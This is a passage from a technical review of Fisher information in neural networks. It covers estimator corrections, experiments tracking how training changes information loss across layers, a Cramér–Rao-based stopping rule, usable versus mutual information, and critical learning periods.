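There is a trap in the definition of δ, which must be the full distance between the two parameter values. Weimar and colleagues write the derivative as

∂μ/∂θ ≈ [μ(θ + Δθ) − μ(θ − Δθ)]/(2Δθ),

in which the full distance is 2Δθ, but they use Δθ in the correction. If Δθ means the same thing in both formulas, the correction is four times too large. Kanitscheider and colleagues' original paper had a similar inconsistency, which a published *Correction* (2016) resolved by placing the two stimuli at θ ± δ/2. A study of depth perception, *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, also uses the full difference between the two stimuli.

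For the artificial images of 256 pixels, Weimar and colleagues drew 150,000 samples at each of θ = −0.03, 0 and 0.03. The full distance is 0.06, and the bias in the input layer is

2 × 256/(150,000 × 0.06²) ≈ 0.95,

compared with a true value of 256. Using 0.03 by mistake would give a correction of 3.8. Either number is small here, but the same mistake would matter with fewer samples or a smaller step.

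The estimate also varies randomly from sample to sample. Kanitscheider and colleagues give its variance as

Var(Ĵ) = [2J²/(2N − d − 5)] · [1 + 4(2N − 3)/(NJδ²) + 4d(2N − 3)/(N²J²δ⁴)].

For large samples, Weimar and colleagues simplify this to

Var(Ĵ)/J² ≈ (8/L)(1 + d/L), with L = JNδ².

In the example, L is about 138,000 and the standard deviation is about 0.8% of J, or 2 units. Random error is therefore a larger concern than the bias. Before trusting a plateau, researchers can use the formula to check that the error stays small at the largest d′.

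### Where the method breaks down

Small samples are the most obvious problem. The variance formula is valid only if N exceeds (d + 5)/2, and the estimate is extremely noisy near that limit. The embedding makes this worse by increasing d. In simulations with 50 neurons, Kanitscheider and colleagues found a typical error of 11% with 250 trials per stimulus. With very few trials, or with neurons that rarely fire, a trained decoder can be more accurate than the corrected formula.

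If δ is too small, the estimate becomes biased and noisy. In the 256-pixel example, a step ten times smaller would give a bias of 95 and a standard deviation of about 21. If δ is too large, the average activations may no longer change linearly between the two values of θ. For example, a neuron that outputs the sign of the average of all 256 pixels has J = F ≈ 163 at θ = 0, but comparing θ = −0.03 with θ = 0.03 and using the variance at zero gives only 151, because the neuron's average output has begun to level off. Weimar and colleagues also report inaccurate results for very small steps, and close but slightly low ones for larger steps.

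The algorithm did not always reach a plateau. In the network trained on Gaussian images, it failed to do so for the output layer at epoch 0. In the one trained on camera images, it failed for the second layer at epochs 0 and 1 and for the fourth at epoch 0. In these cases, Weimar and colleagues used the ordinary J as a rough approximation. The earliest measurements are therefore the least certain, and because J is a lower bound, using it could overstate how much information an untrained network loses.

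The variance formula suggests one reason for these failures. L is proportional to J, so the relative error is largest in the layers with the least information. If a layer kept a thousandth of the information in the 256-pixel images, a 300-dimensional embedding would give a standard deviation of about 43% of J.

Each measurement also applies to only one value of θ. To see how information flow varied with θ, Weimar and colleagues repeated the calculation at 15 values, using three samples of 100,000 images at each. The method requires many noisy images at exactly known, closely spaced values of θ. Researchers can collect these with a motorised stage or a simulator, but not from a set of photographs in which every scene appears once.

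### Other ways to estimate F

Nonparametric estimators assume no particular shape for the distribution. *Non-parametric estimation of Fisher information from real data* (2015) estimates the density at neighbouring parameter values and calculates F from the differences, choosing the step between values to minimise the error. This works for data with few dimensions, but in a wide layer the density is again hard to estimate.

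*Empirical non-parametric estimation of the Fisher Information* (Berisha and Hero, 2014) shows how to estimate the Fisher information F without estimating the density. The method pools equally large samples from two nearby parameter values and connects all the points into a tree with the smallest total length. If the two distributions are the same, about half the links join points from different samples, and this fraction falls as the distributions move apart. For small steps between the parameter values, the drop is proportional to F times the square of the step, so counting these links gives an estimate of F. On Gaussian data with 4 to 14 dimensions, the method was almost as accurate as one that assumed the data were Gaussian.

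Unlike linear methods, the tree can in principle detect any change in the distribution. Weimar and colleagues object that confidence limits for such estimators are hard to calculate and that the results depend strongly on the step. Methods of this kind also typically compare every pair of samples. With 150,000 samples there are over 11 billion pairs, whereas the covariance matrix of a 1,000-dimensional embedding has only a million entries. With a large enough sample, J is a conservative estimate of F, while a nonparametric estimate can err in either direction.

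*Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) estimates F from the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, using only simulated sequences. The method is designed for data that arrive over time and in which each observation can depend on earlier ones.

The restriction to one value of θ may be easier to remove. *A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity* (Ye and Wei, 2026) trains a neural network to transform Gaussian noise into the distribution of responses at any θ. The network learns from all values of θ together, so it can interpolate between them without repeated measurements at each one. It gives J when limited to linear transformations of the noise, and F otherwise.

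In Ye and Wei's simulations with 300 dimensions and a total of only 1,000 samples, their estimates of J followed the true curve closely. They tested F in an easier setting, with 20 dimensions and up to 7,000 samples, and their method succeeded on non-Gaussian data where two methods that assume Gaussian responses failed. They also applied it to recordings of 10,000 to 25,000 neurons in mice, after reducing each recording to 200 dimensions that kept about 70% of the variance. Both J and F were highest for patterns near 90°. However, if training stops short of the best solution, the estimate of F might not be a lower bound. Ye and Wei have not yet tested the method on the layers of a deep network.

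## How Fisher information flow changes as a network trains

The idea that Fisher information flows comes from the physics of waves. Light or microwaves that scatter off an object carry information about its position, size and shape. Hüpfl, Russo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Continuity Equation for the Flow of Fisher Information in Wave Scattering* that this information moves through space much as energy does. Three of them, Lukas Rachbauer, Dorian Bouchet and Stefan Rotter, later worked with Maximilian Weimar on neural networks.

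Physicists describe the flow of electromagnetic energy with the Poynting vector, which they calculate from the electric field E and the magnetic field H at each point. Hüpfl and colleagues replaced each field by its derivative with respect to the unknown parameter θ, which gives the information flux

S = (2/ħω) Re(∂E*/∂θ × ∂H/∂θ),

where ω is the wave's angular frequency and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a small change in θ would leave the field at some point unchanged, no information flows there. The flux obeys a continuity equation, ∇·S = σ, so the net outflow from any small region equals the information that sources in the region create. Sources exist only where the material itself changes with θ. If θ is the horizontal position of a block, for example, the sources are at its left and right faces. Everywhere else the wave conserves the information, even among other obstacles, unless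 a material absorbs part of the wave.

To observe this flow, the researchers sent microwaves into a flat waveguide containing a metal block and 25 small Teflon cylinders. They measured the electric field around the block, shifted the block slightly, measured again, and calculated the flux from the difference. Information about the block's horizontal position flowed out of its right side, and information about its vertical position flowed mainly out of its upper side. Information and energy can travel in different directions. In a simulation where θ was the target's refractive index, 96.3% of the energy travelled left while 98.4% of the information travelled right.

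Weimar's diploma thesis, *Fisher information flow in neural networks* (2022), applied the idea to networks and described their errors as sinks for Fisher information. The analogy is limited because Maxwell's equations guarantee conservation in any lossless material that does not depend on θ, while in a plain network the data processing inequality only rules out gains. Training may or may not achieve conservation.

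### From random weights to near conservation

Weimar and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of data, each time to estimate a single number θ. They paused training at various epochs and estimated the Fisher information F at every layer using the embedding method described in the previous section.

| | Gaussian images | Camera images | Log-normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer widths, input to output | 256, 150, 100, 50, 25, 1 | 432, 800, 100, 25, 5, 1 | 10, 150, 100, 50, 25, 1 |
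| Values of θ | 31, from −1 to 1 | 13, from −1.8 to 1.8 µm | 21, from −7 to 7 |
| Examples per value | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of F at the output after training | almost 100% | about 80% | close to 100% |

Each Gaussian image consists of the 256 noisy pixels described in the first section, each with mean θ and variance 1, so F is 256 at every θ. Before training, the network lost a significant part of F at every non-invertible step.

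A simpler network shows why a network with random weights loses so much of F. Suppose the layers have no activation functions and only multiply their inputs by random Gaussian weights. A change in θ makes all the pixels brighter or darker together, which is a single direction in the 256-dimensional space of images. A random layer with k units captures on average k/256 of that direction, and hence of F. With the widths of the Gaussian network, the layers would retain 59%, 39%, 20%, 10% and finally 0.4% of F. A single unit that gave every pixel the same weight would retain all of F, so the narrowness of the last layer does not by itself cause the loss.

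During training, F rose in every layer until nearly all of the F in the images reached the output. The images' F did not change, so the whole improvement came from the network losing less of it. The amount lost at first is less certain, because the estimator did not converge for the output layer at epoch 0.

### Why the camera network lost a fifth

For the optical experiment, the researchers engraved a "space invader", a figure from an early video game, on a slide and lit it from behind. A motorised stage moved the slide sideways in 0.3 µm steps, and the network had to estimate the slide's position from one camera image. They dimmed the light and exposed each image for only 10 µs, so that camera noise dominated. A bright pixel had a signal of about 2 units on the camera's scale, and the noise level was about 15. The noise did not follow any simple distribution, so there was no formula for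 F or the best estimator. They cropped the images to 18 × 24 pixels, giving the network 432 inputs.

As before, training reduced the loss of information, but only about 80% of F reached the output. The smallest standard error achievable from the output was therefore about 12% larger than the smallest achievable from the images.

Weimar and colleagues suspected that the range of positions caused the information loss. They trained a series of somewhat wider networks on different numbers of positions, and always measured F at the three central positions. The narrower the range, the more information reached the output. The information loss disappeared when a network was trained on only those three positions.

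A two-pixel example shows how a wide range of positions can cause losses. Suppose both pixels have the same amount of independent noise. A small movement of the object changes only the first pixel near one position and only the second pixel, by the same amount, near another. An output that adds the two pixels with equal weights retains half of F at each position. A network could retain more by first estimating roughly where the object is and giving more weight to the pixel that changes there, but noise makes that estimate unreliable. If the object is always near the first position, the network can give the second pixel zero weight without losing any of F.

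The log-normal test suggests that a wide training range is harmless when the same computation works at every θ. Weimar and colleagues took ten Gaussian numbers with mean θ, mixed them with a random matrix and exponentiated the results, which produced correlated, skewed data with frequent outliers. Both steps are invertible, so F is still exactly 10 and the smallest possible standard error is about 0.32. The training range, from −7 to 7, was about 44 times that wide, yet within a few epochs the network conserved F well at θ = 0, where they measured it. In this test, the same weighted sum of the data's logarithms is the best estimator at every θ, whereas in the camera images the most informative pixels probably change as the object moves.

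The range test does not show whether the 20% loss was avoidable. A single output number may be unable to preserve all of F at every position, or a larger network with more training might have done so. Weimar and colleagues also list other possible reasons for such a mismatch: errors in the estimate of F, a bias that cannot be detected with only 13 positions, and too little training data.

A measurement at one value of θ can also be unrepresentative. When they measured F at 15 values of θ in a network trained on Gaussian images, the loss of F varied strongly with θ and was not symmetric around zero. The images contain the same F at every θ, so the unevenness must have arisen in the network. They stopped training early to keep the curves for different layers apart, so this test does not show whether the unevenness persists after full training.

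### Fewer dimensions, but no less information about θ

In the information bottleneck account, a network learns partly by discarding information about its input. In these experiments, the network lost less information about θ as it learned, even though it reduced hundreds of numbers to one. Both can be true, because a network that averages 256 pixels conserves F while discarding almost everything else about the image. But Fisher information about θ does not measure the loss of those other details, so these results are not evidence for or against compression of the input.

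The high values at the end of training partly follow from the network's accuracy. If the output is unbiased and its variance is close to 1/F, its Fisher information must be close to F. By the data processing inequality, the Fisher information of every earlier layer must also be close to F. For the fully trained Gaussian network, the layer measurements therefore add little to what its error already implies. They are more informative earlier in training, and for networks that fall short of the bound, because they can show which layers lose information.

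They do not identify the computation that preserves the information. A layer could represent the average of all the pixels in one unit, or the averages of the left and right halves in two units, and F would be 256 either way. They also do not explain why gradient descent finds weights that conserve F, or show how much a layer retains about anything other than θ, such as the object's vertical position.

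The paper's abstract also states that training beyond the best point "results in information loss due to overfitting". The evidence is a rise in validation loss; the paper does not plot F in the layers of an overfitted network. But bias can raise the loss without reducing F. For example, doubling every output would make the estimates wrong without removing any information.

### A stopping rule from the Cramér–Rao bound

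The mean squared error (MSE) of an estimator is its variance plus the square of its bias. If the bias is negligible, the Cramér–Rao bound implies that the error on new data satisfies

MSE ≥ 1/F, or equivalently MSE × F ≥ 1.

Training error can fall below this limit because a network can memorise the noise in examples it has already processed. Weimar and colleagues therefore propose stopping when MSE × F = 1 on the training data. For the Gaussian images, this happens at a loss of 1/256, or about 0.0039. They argue that the rule removes the need for a separate validation set, because it uses only the training loss and F.

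They tested the rule on all three kinds of data, using much larger networks that could overfit more easily. The network for the camera images had 5,000 units in its first hidden layer, and there were only 11,000 images per position. In each case, the validation loss was near its minimum when the training loss crossed 1/F. For the camera images, the validation loss never quite reached 1/F, but the crossing still gave a good estimate of the best epoch.

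In *Frequentist Parameter Estimation with Supervised Learning*, Nolan, Pezzè and Smerzi (2021) had made a similar proposal for calibrating quantum sensors. They argued that the bound applies to the training loss, so anyone who can calculate the bound beforehand can use it to choose the model and training settings. Weimar and colleagues extended the idea to data with an unknown distribution by estimating F from samples.

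The inequality shows only that an unbiased network whose training loss is below 1/F cannot match that loss on new data. It does not prove that the crossing is the best place to stop, because when the training loss reaches 1/F, the validation loss could still be falling or could have been rising for many epochs. The close match is an experimental finding from three datasets, and it depends on several conditions.

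#### Low bias

A network trained to minimise the average squared error may have some bias in exchange for a lower variance. Suppose θ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so its variance is 1/3, and the data have F = 3. An unbiased estimate then has a variance of at least 1/3. Halving an estimate that reaches this bound pulls it towards zero and reduces the average MSE to 1/6. MSE × F is then 0.5 without any overfitting, so the rule would have stopped training too early. With F = 256, the same effect is only about 1%.

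The range of θ must therefore be wide compared with the standard error, so that guessing near the middle helps little. But the camera experiment showed that a wide range can also make the bound harder to reach.

Diskin, Eldar and Wiesel note in *Learning to Estimate Without Bias* (2021) that learned estimators can do well on average over their training set and still have a large bias at other parameter values. They add a bias penalty to the loss and prove that the resulting estimators approach the Cramér–Rao bound asymptotically.

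Bias was a practical problem for Starshynov, Weimar and colleagues (2025) in *Model-free estimation of the Cramér-Rao bound*. They trained four types of network to locate a small reflective target behind a moving suspension of light-scattering particles. In the first few epochs, the standard deviations of three types were below the bound because those networks initially output zero for every image, and a constant output has no variance but a large bias. One of the three, a densely connected convolutional network, soon approached the bound with little bias, but developed a large bias later in training.

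The MSE includes the squared bias, so a network that always gives the same answer would not trigger the stopping rule. It could trigger a rule based on variance alone, which matters because Weimar and colleagues recommend comparing the output's variance with the bound when the loss is not the MSE. For networks with significant bias, they recommend the form of the bound that applies to biased estimators.

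#### Fisher information that varies with θ

If F depends on θ, the target loss is the average of 1/F over the training range. Weimar and colleagues state this correctly when they introduce the rule, but later refer to averaging F itself in their discussion. If F is 100 for half of the values of θ and 25 for the other half, the average of 1/F is 0.025, while 1 divided by the average F is 0.016. Training until the loss reached 0.016 would risk overfitting.

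Zhang, Duchemin and colleagues (2021), in *Cramér-Rao bound-informed training of neural networks for quantitative MRI*, avoid this problem by dividing each squared error by the bound for that example. An ideal unbiased estimator then has an expected loss of 1 at every parameter value, and values that are hard to estimate do not dominate training. They also split the loss into parts due to bias and variance by repeating the test with fresh noise. Their method relies on a physical model of the scanner's signal with Gaussian noise to calculate the bound.

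#### A network that can come near the bound

If a network's lowest possible error on new data is 1.25/F, its training loss may not reach 1/F until long after its validation loss has started to rise. Weimar and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail this way if the available dataset is too small for the problem, and that the network then needs validation.

This weakens the claim that no validation set is needed, because researchers usually find out whether a network can come near the bound by testing it on new data. An architecture's past success does not guarantee that it will do well on other samples. The best architecture of Starshynov and colleagues came very close to the bound when the sample scattered little light, but its precision varied widely with strongly scattering samples, mainly because it located targets away from the centre less precisely than central ones.

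#### A reliable estimate of F

F was known exactly in the Gaussian and log-normal tests, but for camera images it has to be estimated. The estimate tends to be too low, which makes the target 1/F too high and stops training too soon. Estimating F can also require more data than a validation set would. Weimar and colleagues used 150,000 images at each of three positions, or 450,000 in total, to track information flow in the optical experiment. Setting aside a fifth of the 143,000 images in the optical stopping test for validation would have taken only 28,600.

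The bound is more useful as a benchmark than as a replacement for validation. A validation set can show that a network has stopped improving, but not whether a better network is possible. If an unbiased network's validation error is close to 1/F, a larger or more elaborate one cannot do much better.

### Training networks and devices with Fisher information

Weimar and colleagues also suggest building a network one layer at a time, choosing each layer's weights so that its F equals that of the layer before. This would avoid passing gradients back through the whole network, where they can become extremely small or large. But a layer that merely copies its input conserves F too, so each layer would also have to reduce the dimension or make the information easier to extract.

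Maximising linear Fisher information, J, is one way to train for easier extraction. Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions*, trained a small convolutional network to maximise J at its output. They needed only recordings of noise, because the signal adds to the noise and they could therefore calculate how a weak signal would change the average output.

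One test used simulated Cauchy noise, in which extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite. A linear estimator cannot extract any information from such data directly. During training, J at the output rose until it was close to the true F of the data. The network had transformed the data so that a linear method could use nearly all the information already in the data.

They also trained the network on 10,000 readings from a magnetic sensor, divided into 78 sequences. They had added a weak periodic signal to the recordings, and the network detected this signal much better than the standard methods they compared it with. They trained the network as a whole, so this work did not test layer-by-layer training.

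Weimar and colleagues also hope to apply their analysis to physical neural networks, in which light or another physical process carries out the computation. But the method needs many measurements at known values of θ, which may be unavailable once a device is in use.

Sinha and Wang (2026), in *Fisher-information training of optical sensing front ends from natural fluctuations*, found a way around this for a programmable optical device that sorts incoming light into several detectors. If θ fluctuates naturally, the fraction of photons that reaches each detector varies more than random counting alone would produce. They subtract the counting noise and use the remaining variance V_k at each detector k to approximate the Fisher information per photon:

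F ≈ (1/s²) Σ V_k / p_k,

where p_k is the average fraction of photons at detector k and s² is the variance of θ. The approximation holds when the fluctuations are small enough for the detectors to respond almost linearly. During training s² is a constant factor, so the device can maximise F without anyone knowing s² or the value of θ in any single measurement.

The simulated task was to estimate the separation of two nearby points of light. Changing the settings at random and keeping the direction of change that improved the result was enough to reach 94.1% to 99.9% of the maximum F that quantum mechanics allows. Sinha and Wang have not yet tested the method on a real device, and it measures information only at the detectors, not at successive stages inside the optics. As of December 2026, there also seem to be no independent replications of the layer-by-layer measurements.

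## How Fisher, mutual and usable information differ and relate

Fisher information describes a layer at one value of a parameter θ, while mutual information averages over every value that θ might take. If θ is rarely near zero, a layer can therefore have very high Fisher information at θ = 0 and still provide little information about θ overall. When the activations determine θ precisely, a simple formula links the two measures.

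### From precision to bits

The mutual information I(θ;T) between a parameter and a layer's activations T is the initial uncertainty about θ, h(θ), minus the uncertainty that remains given T. If T determines θ precisely, the remaining uncertainty is roughly Gaussian with variance 1/F(θ). A Gaussian with that variance has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe/F(θ)), so

I(θ;T) ≈ h(θ) − E[½ ln(2πe/F(θ))]

in nats, where E averages over the prior, the assumed distribution of θ.

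For the images of 256 noisy pixels, F is 256 at every θ. If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the formula gives 2.95 bits of mutual information, and the exact value is about 3.03. Quadrupling F would halve the smallest possible standard error and add one bit.

Because the formula averages the logarithm of F, two layers can have equal mutual information but very different precision. Suppose one layer has F = 100 at every θ, while another has F = 1,000 for half of the θ values and F = 10 for the other half. The formula gives both layers the same mutual information, but the smallest average variance of an unbiased estimate of θ is 0.01 for the first layer and about 0.05 for the second.

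Clarke and Barron derived an approximation of this kind in statistics in 1990, for repeated independent observations. Brunel and Nadal applied it to large groups of neurons in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding* (1998). The approximation requires smooth probability densities, only a few unknown parameters, and enough roughly independent noisy observations to make the remaining uncertainty small and Gaussian. Widening a layer of a deterministic network doesn't add independent noisy observations.

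The formula fails badly when F is small. If θ has a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and the data are θ plus Gaussian noise, the true mutual information is ½ ln(1 + F), but the formula gives ½ ln F. At F = 0.01, the formula gives −2.3 nats, while the true value is 0.005. *Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding* (Huang and Zhang, 2016) corrects this by adding the curvature of the log prior to F. In this example the curvature is 1, so the corrected formula is exact. The paper also shows that with several parameters the uncorrected formula can give minus infinity. This would happen if a layer recorded an object's horizontal position well but nothing about its vertical position.

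Neuroscientists have often treated the formula as a lower bound on mutual information. In simulations of sensory neurons, *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) found that it was within 1% of the true value. *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations* (2012) reports good agreement for about 100 neurons, but also that Fisher information can be misleading below about 50. Wei and Stocker (2016), in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and Efficient coding*, show that the formula is an approximation, not a general bound, and can be too high when the noise is small. For example, for a single measurement with Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the formula overstates the mutual information by about 0.4 bits however weak the noise is, because the remaining uncertainty never becomes Gaussian.

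### Where a classifier needs precision

A class label has no Fisher information of its own, but images can vary continuously from one class to another. Let θ be the position along such a path, for example from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive how much information about the label Y remains in a wide layer with a little noise in each neuron:

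I(T;Y) ≈ I(θ;Y) − ½ E[F_cat(θ)/F(θ)].

Here F(θ) is the layer's Fisher information about position, and

F_cat(θ) = Σ_y P′(y|θ)²/P(y|θ)

measures how quickly the class probabilities change with position. The layer loses most where the class probabilities change quickly but its own activations distinguish positions poorly.

Suppose there are two classes, θ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the probability of one class is 1/(1 + e^(−10θ)). F_cat is 25 at the boundary, θ = 0, but only 0.66 at θ = 0.5. If the layer has F = 256 at every θ, it loses about 0.014 bits about the label, and 76% of that loss comes from the 20% of the range closest to the boundary. Extra precision therefore preserves much more information about the label near the boundary than elsewhere.

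This predicts that training a network to classify will stretch its representation near class boundaries, so that F(θ) is high where F_cat(θ) is high. People show a similar effect, called categorical perception, in which two stimuli are easier to tell apart if they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary. F_cat need not peak exactly at the boundary. For two Gaussian classes with different spreads, the peak is usually close by, on the side of the broader class.

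Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first tested the prediction on three Gaussian classes in a plane, using a network with two hidden layers of 32 units and noise in the last hidden layer. After training, that layer was most sensitive at the class boundaries, and mainly to input changes that crossed them. They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units on handwritten digits, and created a series of 31 images that changed gradually from a 4 to a 9. Averaged over ten training runs, F was highest near the point where the network's classification changed. They found the same pattern between a 1 and a 7, and in a network with four hidden layers.

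The agreement is qualitative, since nobody knows the true class probabilities of the intermediate digits. The height of the peak means less than its position because the noise was in the last hidden layer, not the images, so a network could raise F by producing larger activations. (In the networks that Weimar and colleagues studied, F could never exceed its value in the images.) The formula for the lost information assumes that F is finite and that a few features describe the data, though Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal expect the stretching to occur more widely.

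### Lost information and unread information

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also split the cross-entropy loss into parts, which makes clear what both measures leave out. If q(y|T) is the probability that the rest of the network assigns to label y, then

loss = H(Y|X) + [I(X;Y) − I(T;Y)] + E[D(p(y|T) ‖ q(y|T))].

H(Y|X) is the ambiguity in the data, which no network can remove. The difference in square brackets is the information about the label that the network has lost by layer T. The divergence at the end measures the information still present in T that the rest of the network fails to use.

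In the hidden layers of an invertible network such as the i-RevNet, the lost information is zero before, during and after training. Everything the network learns must therefore reduce the unread information, which neither I(T;Y) nor Fisher information measures. By the data processing inequality, no layer contains more mutual or Fisher information than the input. A layer that merely copied the input would get the highest possible score on both measures, so neither can show what a layer's computation achieves.

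### Information that a given decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solve this problem by restricting the decoder. They choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers, and let H_V(Y|T) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any member achieves when it predicts Y from T. H_V(Y) is the lowest cross-entropy without access to T. The usable information is

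I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

The family V must include decoders that ignore T, so that access to T can never make the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, usable information can increase from one layer to the next.

Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But it has almost no usable information for a language-processing program that cannot break the code. Decryption increases the usable information without increasing the mutual information. Usable information also depends on direction, since some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

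A smaller example fits inside a network. Let a and b be two random binary digits, and let the label Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a rule known as XOR. The pair (a, b) determines Y, so their mutual information is one bit. But neither digit alone is correlated with Y, and the best linear decoder, a logistic regression, can do no better than assign a probability of ½ to every case. The linearly usable information is zero. Now add a layer with two ReLU units,

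t₁ = ReLU(a + b) and t₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1).

The label equals t₁ − 2t₂, so a linear decoder can read it perfectly, and the usable information rises from zero to one bit.

Researchers often train linear decoders, called linear probes, on a network's activations while leaving its weights unchanged. They usually report accuracy, which can lead to a different conclusion than usable information. In the XOR example, a linear rule that answers 1 unless both digits are 0 gets three of the four cases right, although the linearly usable information in the raw digits is zero. Cross-entropy penalises the one confident mistake enough to cancel the gain from the three correct answers.

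Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, because the error depends on how complex the decoders are. For linear predictors with bounded weights, inputs and targets, Xu and colleagues prove an error limit that shrinks as 1/√N for N samples and does not depend on the number of dimensions, so it is the same for a layer of any width. With 10,000 samples, and inputs and targets of length at most 1, the error stays below about 0.32 nats with 90% confidence.

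#### The same effect in linear Fisher information

Linear Fisher information J behaves the same way. For example, squaring a Gaussian number raised J for the standard deviation from 0 to 2, while Fisher information F stayed at 2.

The connection with usable information is exact in a simple case. For linear predictors with a constant Gaussian error, Xu and colleagues show that usable information reduces to the variance of the target times R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. If θ varies with variance v over a range so narrow that the average activations change linearly and their covariance stays constant, then

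R² = vJ/(1 + vJ).

If J = 256 and θ has a standard deviation of 1/16, its variance v is 1/256, so vJ = 1 and the regression explains half of the variance. J therefore measures how well a linear decoder can recover θ near one value of θ.

### Learning and forgetting the fine labels

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks as decoders on layer activations and subtracted each decoder's cross-entropy on test data from H(Y). The result is a lower bound on mutual information, apart from sampling error.

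One task used to study usable information came from neuroscience experiments. The network received the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target. It had to choose the side whose target matched the checkerboard's more common colour. The task requires that colour only until the network has found the correct side. After training, the last layer of a small ReLU network had about one bit of usable information about the side and almost none about the colour. In a version with ten colours, usable information about the correct answer increased with depth, which mutual information cannot do.

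The starting weights also mattered. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained networks to output the colour, the networks kept some colour information after switching to the main task. Longer pretraining on colour left more of this information and lowered accuracy on new data.

Their main experiment used a ResNet-18, a common residual network, and ten numbered classes of small colour photographs. They trained the network to report only whether a photograph's class number was odd or even, which takes one bit. Usable information about the ten original classes nevertheless rose early in training. Around epoch 100 it fell, until the last layer held no usable information about the class beyond the odd-or-even answer. Validation accuracy kept rising during this fall.

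This rise and fall resembles the fitting and compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, but it depended on the training settings. The later fall occurred only with batches of 128 images or fewer. It also disappeared when the initial learning rate was 0.01 instead of 0.1, although validation accuracy was only slightly lower, at 95.8% compared with 96.5% to 96.8% at higher rates. On a dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups, the network ended with little unnecessary information about the classes, but showed no visible rise and fall.

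For that dataset, Kleinman and colleagues tried to produce the rise deliberately by training on the 100 classes for 20 epochs before switching to the 20 groups. Final accuracy on the groups increased from 83.5% to 85.6%. They interpret this as evidence that learning extra information and later discarding it helps. But the pretrained network also received more detailed labels, which could explain the improvement even if discarding information doesn't help.

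The most important objection is that the results depend on the decoder. The ResNet-18 almost certainly gave different photographs different activations throughout training. If so, the true mutual information with the ten classes hardly changed, and the fall in usable information shows that the classes became harder to extract, not that the network erased them. Kleinman and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful decoder would approach the mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that the amount of information a learner can use depends on the predictor as well as the representation.

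If we want to find out what the rest of a network can use, we have a reason to choose decoders that resemble its remaining layers. Kleinman and colleagues used a nonlinear decoder on a ResNet-18 layer that is followed only by a linear classifier. If the nonlinear decoder could not distinguish the ten classes even when trained well, a linear one probably could not either. Comparing several decoders would help separate a change in how accessible the information is from a failure to train one decoder.

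### Fisher information about the weights

Many machine-learning papers use "Fisher information" for a network's sensitivity to its own weights. If p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to label y, this quantity is the matrix

F_w = E[∇_w log p_w(y|x) ∇_w log p_w(y|x)ᵀ],

where the average uses real inputs x but labels y that the network's own predictions generate. A small change δw in the weights changes the predictions by a divergence of about ½ δwᵀF_wδw. F_w therefore shows how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the network's behaviour. It does not limit how well anyone can estimate an object's position from a layer, and the data processing inequality for layers does not apply to it.

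In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tracked the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) because the full matrix is too large to compute. The trace rose sharply early in training, then fell as test accuracy levelled off but still improved slightly. They called the two periods memorisation and forgetting.

#### Blurred images and critical periods

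They connected this pattern to critical periods, the stages of early life in which poor sensory input can permanently impair an animal's abilities. A child with an untreated cataract, for example, may never develop normal vision in the affected eye. To imitate a cataract, they shrank photographs from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. They trained a convolutional network on these blurred images for some number of epochs and then on normal images for another 160.

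If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal. Blurring the images for only 40 epochs did the most damage when it began around epoch 30 and had little effect late in training.

The network's falling learning rate does not fully explain the critical period. The rate dropped by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs it was only about 5% of its initial value, and the network could no longer change quickly. But a longer critical period appeared even with a constant learning rate. Critical periods also appeared in a residual network and in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits.

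Turning the images upside down or swapping the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with pure noise did less damage than blurring them, perhaps because a network trained on blurred images learns that images have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same epochs as the trace of F_w in a normally trained network. Normal training concentrated the trace in the middle layers, while blurring the images for 100 epochs moved much of it to the top layers, where it stayed after the images became sharp. If the blur ended earlier, the network could partly reverse the shift.

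But the Fisher trace can fall without a network forgetting anything. Consider a network with two weights that predicts a label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w₁w₂)) whenever the input is 1. If both weights grow together from 0.1 to 1.2 and then to 3, the trace rises from 0.005 to 0.45 and then falls to 0.002. It rises because each weight amplifies the effect of the other, and falls because the predicted probability gets close to 1. So although the blurring experiments are good evidence for critical periods, the trace alone is weak evidence that forgetting ends them.

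#### From the weights to the activations

Achille, Rovere and Soatto argued that less information in the weights should mean less information in the activations. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) formalized this argument in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* They measure the information in the weights by how precisely the weights must be stored to keep the training loss low. If the Fisher information in the weights, F_w, is small, the weights tolerate a lot of noise. Adding that noise also makes the activations noisy, which obscures small differences between inputs. The "effective information" in the activations is the information about the input that remains despite this noise, so it must be low if F_w is low.

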